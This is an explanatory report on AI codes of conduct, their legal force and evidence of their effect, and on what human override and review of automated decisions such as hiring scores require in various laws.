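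The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three large Chinese developers, had not signed, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

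Meta refused outright to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). The Commission's Henna Virkkunen took the opposite view, that signing gives companies "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Virkkunen has the better case on uncertainty, because a company that refuses has to work out for itself what will satisfy the Commission. Kaplan's complaint about scope is harder to dismiss. If the code does require more than the Act, signers take on extra obligations, and a company with good lawyers could reasonably prefer to make its own case that it complies.

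The dispute has limited importance for the applicant with 58 points, because the employer chooses the weights and the threshold, and the code of practice doesn't cover either. If the employer's tool runs on a signatory's model, the code requires the model's developer to document it for the companies that build on it, which may help the tool's developer find faults.

### The UK's statutory code

Some codes are required by statute rather than left to volunteers. UK regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a code of practice on using personal data to develop and use AI and to make automated decisions. The code must include guidance on children's data, and an independent panel will examine the text before it goes to Parliament. In August, the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) that the code was unlikely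 to take effect until 2027.

Commentators on the same regulations describe the future code's status differently. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, calls it "non-binding, authoritative guidance" that adds no new legislation. Arnold & Porter expects it to have the same weight as the ICO's existing codes on children's data and data sharing. Courts must take those codes into account in relevant cases, and the ICO must consider them when it enforces the law.

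Under the Data Protection Act 2018, failing to follow one of the existing codes doesn't by itself make an organisation liable. But a court must take a provision of a code into account if it is relevant to a question before the court and was in force at the time the question concerns. Britain's Highway Code works similarly. Many of its rules are only advice, and ignoring them is not in itself an offence, but it can count against a driver in court.

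Suppose the finished code advises recruiters to read the whole application before confirming a rejection, and an employer's staff spend five seconds on each. To win, a rejected applicant still has to show that the employer broke data protection law, not just that it ignored the code. But if the case depends on whether human involvement was "meaningful", the judge has to consider the code's advice. The employer can still argue that the involvement was meaningful, but it will have to explain why five seconds was enough.

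The code will cover every organisation subject to the UK GDPR, including some with no presence in the UK. Arnold & Porter stresses that an employer that buys a screening tool remains responsible for the decisions it makes with it. Voluntary codes tend to attract organisations that are already careful, while the employers most in need of one can decline to join. A statutory code applies to those employers regardless, although they may not realise that it covers their hiring process.

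### Standards and guidance

Codes of conduct overlap with technical standards and regulators' guidance, and a document's name doesn't always show which of these it is. The differences are easiest to see with a single requirement, such as testing a hiring tool for bias every year.

A code might contain that requirement and little more. A technical standard would specify what to measure, how many applicants to include in the sample and what records to keep. One common measure divides the pass rate of one group by that of another. If 60 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men pass, the ratio is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. Two testers who follow the same standard should get the same answer. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish standards, and auditors can certify organisations against some of them, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation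 manages AI. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has the right procedures, but it doesn't show that any particular applicant's score is correct.

Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law. On bias testing, it might explain when the law requires a test and what the regulator expects to see in the results. From 31 March to 29 May 2026, the ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions. Reed Smith, another law firm, expects the responses to inform the statutory code as well, so the two texts may give much the same advice. Even so, a judge will have to consider the code but can disregard the guidance.

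### Three routes to legal force

Even a voluntary code can have legal consequences, and it can acquire them in three ways.

A legislature can make the code a safe harbour. In a strong version, the US children's online privacy law of 1998 lets industry groups write guidelines for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to approve, and treats a company that follows the approved guidelines as complying with the corresponding rules. Weaker versions give the company a defence or a presumption in its favour, as Colorado's 2024 AI law did before the legislature replaced it. The EU's code for general-purpose models is weaker still, because a developer can use it only to help demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and only until an official European standard is available. A developer that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the obligations it covers.

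A safe harbour gives companies a strong reason to follow a code, but it also determines who bears the harm from the errors that remain. If the employer runs every test the code requires and the tool still wrongly rejects 700 suitable people, a full safe harbour protects the employer and may leave the 700 with no claim. Whether that is acceptable depends on how demanding the code is. Companies that help to write their own safe harbour have an interest in making it easy to meet, which is a good reason to require a regulator's approval.

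A court deciding whether an organisation took reasonable care can also treat a respected code as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Following the code helps the organisation's case and ignoring it hurts, but neither is decisive. The classic American example is a 1932 judgment about two tugboats, one of them the *T. J. Hooper*, that lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An employer that follows a weak industry code on automated hiring could likewise be held responsible.

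The last route is the law against misleading the public. A company that says it follows a code, and doesn't, may have deceived its customers. In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. ConductAtlas notes in *Microsoft Responsible AI Principles* that this power covers public statements about AI ethics and safety that differ materially from what a company does. Under EU consumer law, which is more specific, breaking a code can be a misleading practice if the company has told consumers it is bound by the code, the commitment is firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect what consumers decide to buy.

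Under this test, the rule in Microsoft's draft that a model must not hide its actions from auditors is specific enough to check, but the general principle that people matter more than AI is not. Microsoft also calls the code a north star, which makes it harder to argue that the company gave a firm commitment about its current models. Companies can avoid this kind of liability by keeping their promises vague or making none, so the law may discourage the precise commitments that would be most useful.

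It also mainly protects consumers who relied on the promise. A job applicant didn't choose or buy the employer's screening tool, and may never have heard of its developer's code. An employer that bought the tool because of the code has a better chance of a claim against the developer, especially if the contract includes the promise.

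## Whether codes of conduct change behaviour

A company that breaks a voluntary code usually faces no legal penalty, so a rejected applicant gains little from the code unless companies follow it anyway. To test whether they do, researchers have run an experiment on software developers, scored AI companies against their public promises, and measured pollution from chemical plants whose owners had adopted an industry code. The results are mostly discouraging.

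### The case for codes

The best argument for codes of conduct is that they can draw on what developers know. The developer of a hiring tool knows what it measures and where it tends to fail, while a regulator has to ask. A code can also change faster than a statute, which matters when the software changes every few months. And companies that helped write a rule should be more likely to follow it, because they understand its purpose and have already agreed that it is workable.

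Developers know their own systems best, but they don't always fix the faults they know about. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to keep emissions within the legal limits only when they detected an official test. Its software engineers raised objections with managers but didn't go to the authorities, as McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recount in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). Developers also know less about how each customer uses their tools. In the hiring example, the employer chose the threshold of 60.

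How fast a code changes depends on who has to agree. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about models more powerful than any then available. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that by September, when eight more companies signed, the White House had changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best. Few statutes change within two months, but some codes also change slowly. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, did not update its 1992 code of ethics until 2018, so the same text applied throughout the rise of the commercial web.

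### An experiment with software developers

McNamara and colleagues tested whether the ACM's code changes developers' decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked each to imagine joining a fictional company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then faced the same 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions developers had posted online, and picked one of two actions or "unsure".

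The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home. Five of the 49 professionals with the code chose to do so, against six of the 56 without it. In another, which resembled the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals with the code and 21 of the 56 without it were willing to write the test-evading software.

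This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. The comparison group had also been told that ethics mattered, so the experiment measured only what the code's text added to a general appeal. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment was probably too small to detect the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten. Reading a code once for a survey also differs from working under it for years, with training and colleagues who take it seriously. Evidence from other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

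Knowing about a real scandal seemed to matter more. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen affair afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to write the software. Students were not assigned to follow the news, and those who do may be more cautious anyway. Still, the result suggests that a code for recruiters might work better if it described real wrongful rejections instead of stating general principles.

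### What AI companies did after promising

Individual developers rarely control what their employer does, so evidence about whole companies is more useful. In 2024, Apple became the 16th company to join the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

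The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | What it involves | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Helping people recognise AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publishing what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Work on safety, privacy and protecting children | 55% |
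| Information sharing | Telling other companies and governments about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Supporting beneficial research and public education | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Model-weight security | Protecting the trained model from theft | 23% |

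Wang and colleagues also give the figure for model-weight security as 17%. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list among the companies scoring zero but credit with full marks in their detailed results. Model-weight security has the lowest score either way. The top score of 92% is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got those marks automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

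A low score can mean either that a company did nothing or that it kept its work secret, so the scores don't show that the companies broke half their promises. They had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. It is odd, though, that the companies scored so badly on rewards for reporting faults, since a reward scheme can't work unless people know about it.

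In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but any company would do that to sell its products, even if it had promised the President nothing.

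The first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. The first seven may have had more say over the wording, and companies may follow rules they helped to shape, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the commitments better suited those companies' existing practices. Six of the seven also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, so signing early doesn't seem to explain the higher scores.

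### The chemical industry's code

Chemical companies provide a better test, because the US government was already recording their pollution when they adopted a code. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress every year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

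King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with non-members, using government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies.

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. The weight was one divided by the number of pounds that a plant could spill before it had to report an accident. Ten pounds of a chemical with a one-pound limit therefore counted as 10, while 10,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit counted as 2.
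2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted was dirtier than its peers.
3. They measured how each company's emissions changed from year to year, both in total and relative to the prediction.

King and Lenox found that members of the code they studied were larger and better known than other companies, but also polluted more than was typical for their size and type of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler version of the analysis they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. However, this stricter version relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The code probably didn't speed up improvement, and the evidence that it slowed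 improvement is weak.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at much the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

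The incentives help explain the disappointing result. A company with a poor record gains the most from a respected badge, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done the work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding, in which a company that does nothing still shares in the better reputation that other companies' efforts produce. A recruitment code designed the same way would be open to similar abuse, since an employer with a badly biased tool could join, assess itself and advertise its membership.

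The result also counts against the idea that companies follow rules they helped to write. The members' own association produced Responsible Care, yet members did no better than non-members. Many smaller members may have had little influence on the text, but the same would be true of almost any industry code.

### Outside checks and the threat of law

Supporters of codes reply that Responsible Care was badly designed and that better enforcement could repair it. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing later in the trade press, described compliance and auditing as mandatory. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, one of the code's main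 critics, cites a federal report that credits the research with helping the scheme achieve its promise. This evidence shows that the rules became stricter, but not that members' emissions then fell faster than other companies' did.

The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. King and Lenox cite work by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry and less competition between them, so the regulator may not be the only reason for the institute's success.

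King and Lenox conclude from cases like these that a code probably needs "informed outsiders" who can inspect members and punish them. The conditions listed in the later Tuck School of Business article are pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules. Wang and colleagues would add precise wording and commitments that suit each company's role. The White House, for example, asked companies that largely don't develop models to protect model weights, and asked all companies to "protect children" without saying what would count as doing so. These conditions are plausible, but they come from comparing a handful of schemes, so it's hard to say which matters most.

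For the employer with 10,000 applicants, a promise to "review rejections fairly" would fail most of these tests. A better promise would be to have a recruiter reread 100 randomly chosen rejections each month without seeing the scores, and to let an outside auditor check the results.

Another reply is that even a weak code helps prepare for legislation. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and they remained in place after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. Legislators can also learn from the commitments which promises are too vague to enforce.

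But a code can also delay a law. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only where the public and the government saw an industry as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Those industries are the most likely to face new regulation, and Basta reports the argument that Responsible Care began as a way to avoid it. If companies follow codes partly because they fear regulation, a code that leads legislators to hold off also gives companies less reason to follow it.

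### Why there are so few GDPR codes

Sector codes under the GDPR have the outside approval and monitoring that the chemical code lacked, but there are few of them.

*GDPR codes of conduct* (2026), a map published in April by the French data protection regulator, CNIL, shows 21 codes. The European Data Protection Board's register, *Codes of conduct*, had 39 entries in mid-2026, but some are rules for accrediting monitors, and the code for German credit bureaus appears twice. Together, the two lists contain at least 29 different approved codes, eight years after the GDPR took effect.

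The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counted only eight codes of conduct, two EU-wide and six national. The register lists more than three times as many, but the real increase since then is smaller because the register includes national codes from before 2024 that the Commission seems to have missed.

Businesses told the European Commission that the requirements were burdensome, especially the need to set up an accredited monitoring body. They also complained that regulators didn't engage with them and took too long to approve codes. The EU Cloud Code of Conduct's *5 Years of GDPR* adds that regulators miss the GDPR's deadlines, and that EU-wide codes are delayed when regulators haven't settled which of them is in charge. The organisation behind that paper runs such a code and would benefit from faster approval, but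 the Commission also wants clearer timelines.

The benefit of this effort is modest, because members must still comply with the GDPR and can still misinterpret it, as the German credit bureaus did. An association can avoid this work by publishing a code without a monitor or a regulator's approval, but that code would be much closer to the original Responsible Care.

Few of the approved codes have much to do with decisions about individuals. Italy has one for credit assessment systems and another for job agencies, and Luxembourg has one for temporary employment agencies. The German credit code covers record-keeping, not scoring. Many of the others cover matters such as cloud computing, water meters and the pastoral work of Danish parish councils.

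The research has the same gap. None of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators measures whether a person can get a decision reconsidered. The nearest ones concern testing for bias and reporting on societal risks. King and Lenox could compare companies only because American law required large plants to report their emissions. Employers don't have to report how many suitable applicants they turn away, and most don't know. The closest equivalent is New York City's bias audits, which compare how applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups fare. But the audits don't show whether any particular rejection was wrong, and few employers publish them.

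## Human override and human review: what they require

No matter how good the code of conduct is, the applicant with 58 points stays rejected unless somebody has the power to change the result. Laws and company policies call this power "oversight", "intervention" or "a human in the loop", similar phrases that cover several different arrangements.

### Four powers

A person can have four kinds of power over an automated decision system.

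1. Approval: the output has no effect until a person agrees to it.
2. Replacement: a person can substitute their own decision for the output.
3. Review on request: a person reconsiders a decision after the affected person objects.
4. Shutdown: a person can stop the whole system.

Approval, replacement and shutdown are forms of human override. Review on request is human review.

The employer with 10,000 applicants could have any one of these without the others. Suppose the tool queues its rejections each evening and sends them when a recruiter clicks "release". The recruiter has the power of approval, but if the only alternative is to hold back the whole batch, they can't send the applicant with 58 points to interview. At another company, the tool sends rejections by itself, and recruiters can move anyone they like onto the interview list. They can replace any output, but the tool doesn't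 wait for their approval, so rejected applicants stay rejected if no recruiter opens their files. A third employer might have only a complaints officer who rereads applications when someone objects, and a fourth only an IT manager who can switch the tool off but can't see the applications.

It is probably common for reviewers to be able to replace individual decisions but not shut the system down, and this wastes what they learn. A recruiter who corrects 40 scores in a week because the tool misreads career breaks has good evidence of a fault. If that recruiter can't stop the tool, or get someone else to, the applicants whose files they don't reach keep their wrong scores. Switching the tool off is also hard for an employer that has no other way to get through 10,000 applications. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, therefore suggests having a fallback, such as a manual process,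 while developers repair the system.

In Britain, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a consultation draft, also distinguishes "human involvement", which happens while the decision is being made, from "human intervention", which happens afterwards, when the affected person asks for it. Spot checks don't count as intervention, because the affected person doesn't start them. A recruiter who rereads 100 random rejections a month may find more faults than a complaints officer does, but the applicant with 58 points is still entitled to ask for a review.

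### What makes the power real

A reviewer first needs the authority to disagree. The ICO wrote in 2019 that reviewers need "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation. Some reviewers have more authority to agree than to disagree. If a junior recruiter can confirm a rejection alone but needs a manager's signature to reverse one, agreeing is always easier.

Reviewers' training should cover how the system fails as well as how to use it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes advice that reviewers should learn healthy scepticism and have some idea of how often the system could be wrong. In the invented figures used earlier, the tool refused 9,500 people, 700 of them wrongly, which is about one in 14. A recruiter who knows this and has confirmed 200 refusals in a row should suspect they have missed about 15 mistakes.

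The reviewer also needs the underlying evidence, in this case the application. Someone who sees only the score and a chart of trait ratings can only compare the software's outputs with each other. Some tools estimate which inputs pushed a particular output up or down, and some systems attach a confidence score to each output. These can show a reviewer where to look, but they wouldn't reveal that the applicant described three years of relevant work in words the software didn't recognise.

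Reviewers need time to read, and employers bought the software to save that time. The ICO's toolkit recommends a manageable caseload and enough staff for reviewers to spend appropriate time on each task. It also suggests planting misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful.

Finally, it has to be safe for reviewers to disagree with the software. Nevada's unemployment agency planned to have software draft rulings on benefit appeals, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. According to a description quoted in Frank Pasquale's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025), the referee responsible for the ruling would either sign the draft or, if they disagreed with it, revise it, and the agency would then "investigate the discrepancy". Such investigations might be a sensible way to find faults in the software. But because only disagreement triggers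 them, a referee with a full caseload could easily learn to avoid disagreeing. The agency could remove most of this pressure by also investigating a random sample of agreements.

Meeting one of these conditions doesn't make up for missing another. A well-trained recruiter with full authority but no time will confirm much the same rejections as an untrained one.

### How the legal texts compare

The six texts below differ in which power they require and in how many of these conditions they mention.

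| Text | Power required | Authority and training | Time | Evidence | Protection for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's Act | Review on request | Both | Not mentioned | Primary evidence | Not mentioned |
| UK draft guidance on safeguards | Review on request | Both | Not mentioned | All relevant data, plus anything the person adds | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Replacement and shutdown | Both | "Necessary support" | Enough to interpret the output | Not mentioned |
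| EU Platform Work Directive | A human decision to close an account; replacement; review on request | Both | Sufficient staff | Not specified | Yes |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A human final decision when stakes are high | Both, with more training at higher stakes | Not mentioned | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| California's 2024 health insurance law | A clinician's decision to refuse care | A licence and relevant clinical competence | Not mentioned | The patient's clinical history and circumstances | Not mentioned |

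The Colorado General Assembly wrote one of the more exact definitions of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, the kinds of data used, and the main factors behind the output. Developers must give deployers instructions for the review. The ban on defaulting to the output is the hardest part to enforce because it concerns the reviewer's reasoning. The duty to consider primary evidence is easier to check, since most systems record whether anyone opened the file.

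The UK draft has similar provisions, and adds that employers should record how the reviewer examined the decision, and should analyse the outcomes. If reviewers regularly change challenged decisions, the system itself may need repair.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, is mainly a rule about design. Developers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools, must build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept an output even when other evidence shows it is wrong), disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties, which now start in December 2027 for hiring tools, guarantee that somebody can step in but don't require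 anyone to review a particular rejection. The Act requires human approval only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits. Two people must then separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps such as Uber's, and EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The directive is the only one of the six texts that protects the people who oversee the software. Platforms may not dismiss them, discipline them or otherwise treat them badly for doing their job, including overriding the software. The directive does not cover ordinary job applicants, but other laws could easily copy its protection for reviewers.

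Canada's directive binds federal departments and sets stricter requirements for decisions with more serious effects. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the answers place the system on one of four levels, ranging from little impact that is easy to reverse to very high, irreversible impact. The software may decide alone on the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision on the upper two. This reserves scarce human time for decisions where mistakes do the most harm. However, the department fills in its own questionnaire, and a low-stakes error repeated 50,000 times can add up to a lot of harm.

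California's Senate Bill 1120 requires a human decision-maker only when care may be restricted, which is when the patient most needs one. Since January 2025, a health insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The software may still approve care, so easy approvals remain fast.

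None of the six sets a minimum review time per file. Colorado's rules treat a reviewer's time as relevant when a deployer argues that its software had no material influence, but the Act's definition of the review an applicant can ask for does not mention time.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Most of these rules assume that people are owed some human judgement when a decision matters enough. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines whether that assumption can be justified, mainly for state decisions such as bail and welfare. Huq argues that every machine decision already involves human choices, because people choose the training data, the factors and the goal of every automated system. The right therefore has to be a right to have a person act after the software has classified someone.

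The argument for the right has four premises:

1. People decide more accurately than software.
2. People can weigh facts that the designers did not foresee.
3. Affected people can hold a human decision-maker to account.
4. Deciding about someone in person shows them respect.

The conclusion is that anyone subject to a serious decision has a right to have a person make it. Each premise supports this conclusion on its own, so an opponent has to answer all of them.

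#### Accuracy

Huq replies that where software and people can do the same task, the software will often make fewer mistakes overall, and adding a person can make things worse. In Huq's example, the US Supreme Court from 2005 turned fairly mechanical federal sentencing guidelines into advice that judges could depart from. Differences between judges then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and by some accounts so did racial disparities. Huq admits that disparity alone doesn't prove a flaw, since some of it might have reflected real differences between offenders, but doubts that it did.

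In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the argument that human failings justify replacing people with machines. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, and would not let software make decisions with an ethical component or answer causal questions that correlational data can't settle. That leaves a large class of predictions, including most hiring scores, whose accuracy is an empirical question. For these, as the privacy lawyer Min argued, the accuracy argument for human review weakens as the software improves.

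#### Unforeseen facts

Huq takes the second premise more seriously because of a case that data scientist Cathy O'Neil described. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq objects that reviewers who correct mistakes like the one in Catherine Taylor's case will also reverse some correct decisions. In the hiring example, suppose recruiters review all 9,500 refusals and let through half of the 700 suitable people, but also 5% of the 8,800 unsuitable ones. They would correct 350 errors and make 440 new ones.

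The result changes if the people who ask for a review are more likely than average to have a good case. With the same error rates, review reduces the total number of mistakes whenever more than one in 11 of those who ask are suitable. About one in 14 of all refused applicants are suitable, so those who ask need to be only slightly more likely to be suitable than the rest. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors than merit of who appeals. That may be right, but merit needs only a little influence for review to reduce mistakes. The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equal, although a wrongly accepted applicant takes up an interview slot and a wrongly refused one may miss out on a job.

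Huq also objects that some rules list in advance the only facts that matter, so an unexpected fact can't change the outcome. If the software does lack a relevant factor, Huq, like Citron, would rather repair the system than correct one case at a time. Correcting individual cases may even delay the repair.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest decisions as well as control of the whole system. That seems better, because someone has to discover that a factor is missing. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help to diagnose wider problems. An employer that tracks why reviewers change decisions, as the ICO advises, can correct individual decisions and also learn what to fix in the system.

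#### Accountability

Huq gives no separate answer on accountability, but discusses the related demand that officials give reasons. The state often acts without giving any, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Software does have reasons behind it, which its designers built in beforehand. Those reasons may not satisfy a rejected applicant, since the designers never considered the applicant's case and won't answer questions about it. Under Nevada's plan, a referee could likewise sign reasons they hadn't worked out themselves. Pasquale argues that people should supply the reasons.

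Accountability requires an identifiable person who can explain a decision and answer for it, but that person need not have handled the file. The executive who set the threshold at 60 had far more influence over the 9,500 refusals than any recruiter did. The third premise therefore supports requiring a named person to be responsible for the system at least as well as it supports requiring a human decision in each case.

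#### Respect

On respect, Huq argues that appearing before a hurried official who ranks you and airs your failings can be humiliating, and that an impersonal machine might spare people that. He suggests that the wish for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference that the next generation won't share. Cary Coglianese agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, pointing to eBay, where customers settle disputes with a fully automated tool and seem happy to return. However, Lat reports in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* that some research has found that people see human judges as fairer than AI ones.

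The best replies don't depend on people's preferences. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that when a decision can change a life, somebody must take responsibility for applying it to this particular person, knowing what it will mean for them. Without that, the person doesn't get the respect owed to any human being, even if the software gave the right answer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue from democratic principles that those who judge should be open to judgment themselves, and software isn't, since it never stands trial.

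Huq calls mercy a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, disagree, arguing that a humane legal system can't do without mercy and that no machine could provide it. Both claims can be true, since a defendant may have no right to mercy and still have a fair complaint about a court that is incapable of it.

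These arguments are strongest for a judge sentencing a defendant or a doctor treating a patient, where the relationship already carries its own duties. Susienka's examples include refusing to cover life-saving treatment, which fits California's clinician rule. The arguments are much weaker for an employer that has never met its 10,000 applicants and would otherwise spend a few seconds considering each one.

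Huq concludes that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a tool that meets common industry standards and doesn't rely on flawed data. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also thinks the existing European right has failed to deliver accuracy or protect dignity, but would keep people involved at other points: before the system runs, after it decides, and in overall charge of it. The objections seem to defeat a general right to a human decision, but they leave room for narrower rights, such as a right to a clinician's judgement before an insurer refuses care, and for review on request where a reasonable share of requests concern mistaken decisions.

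### The moral crumple zone

Adding a person to the process can also make accountability worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisation behind it.

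One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators believed the valve was shut, acted accordingly and took much of the blame.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with a bicycle. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattention, a predictable result of asking someone to watch a car that nearly always drives itself.

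A useful test of an operator's responsibility for a harm is whether a careful person in the same position, with the same information and time, could have prevented it. If so, the operator shares responsibility with whoever designed the job. If not, blaming the operator is unfair and useless, because a replacement will fail in the same way. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who feared that overseers would become "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

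### Thirty seconds per file

Suppose the employer gives its recruiters authority, training and access to every application, but only 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing all 10,000 applications would take about 83 hours. At an ordinary reading speed, a recruiter could read roughly 120 words in 30 seconds, perhaps a quarter of a one-page CV.

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process only sped up payment for routine, inexpensive tests and treatments. A licensed doctor signed each rejection, so a rule that required only a clinician's signature would have changed nothing. California's rule also requires the clinician to consider the patient's history, which can't be done in 1.2 seconds.

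A 30-second review is less clear-cut, because some files need no more time than that. A recruiter can see almost at once that an applicant for a driving job has no licence. A legal minimum of three minutes would waste time on such files and might still be too short for others. The variation in review times would be more telling. Someone who reads properly will spend ten seconds on one file and six minutes on another, while 30 seconds on every file suggests that the reviewer is working to a time limit rather than judging each case.

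Elish's concept fits well when a rejected applicant complains and the employer blames the recruiter who signed, because the employer set a pace at which nobody could have read the applications carefully. Usually, though, nobody discovers the mistake, so there is no blame to absorb. The signature still protects the employer by making the rejection look like a human decision that needs no further explanation.

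The same 83 hours would be enough for ten-minute reviews of 500 people who asked for one. The other rejected applicants would get no human attention, but they probably got little from a 30-second review.

### An agent with hundreds of steps

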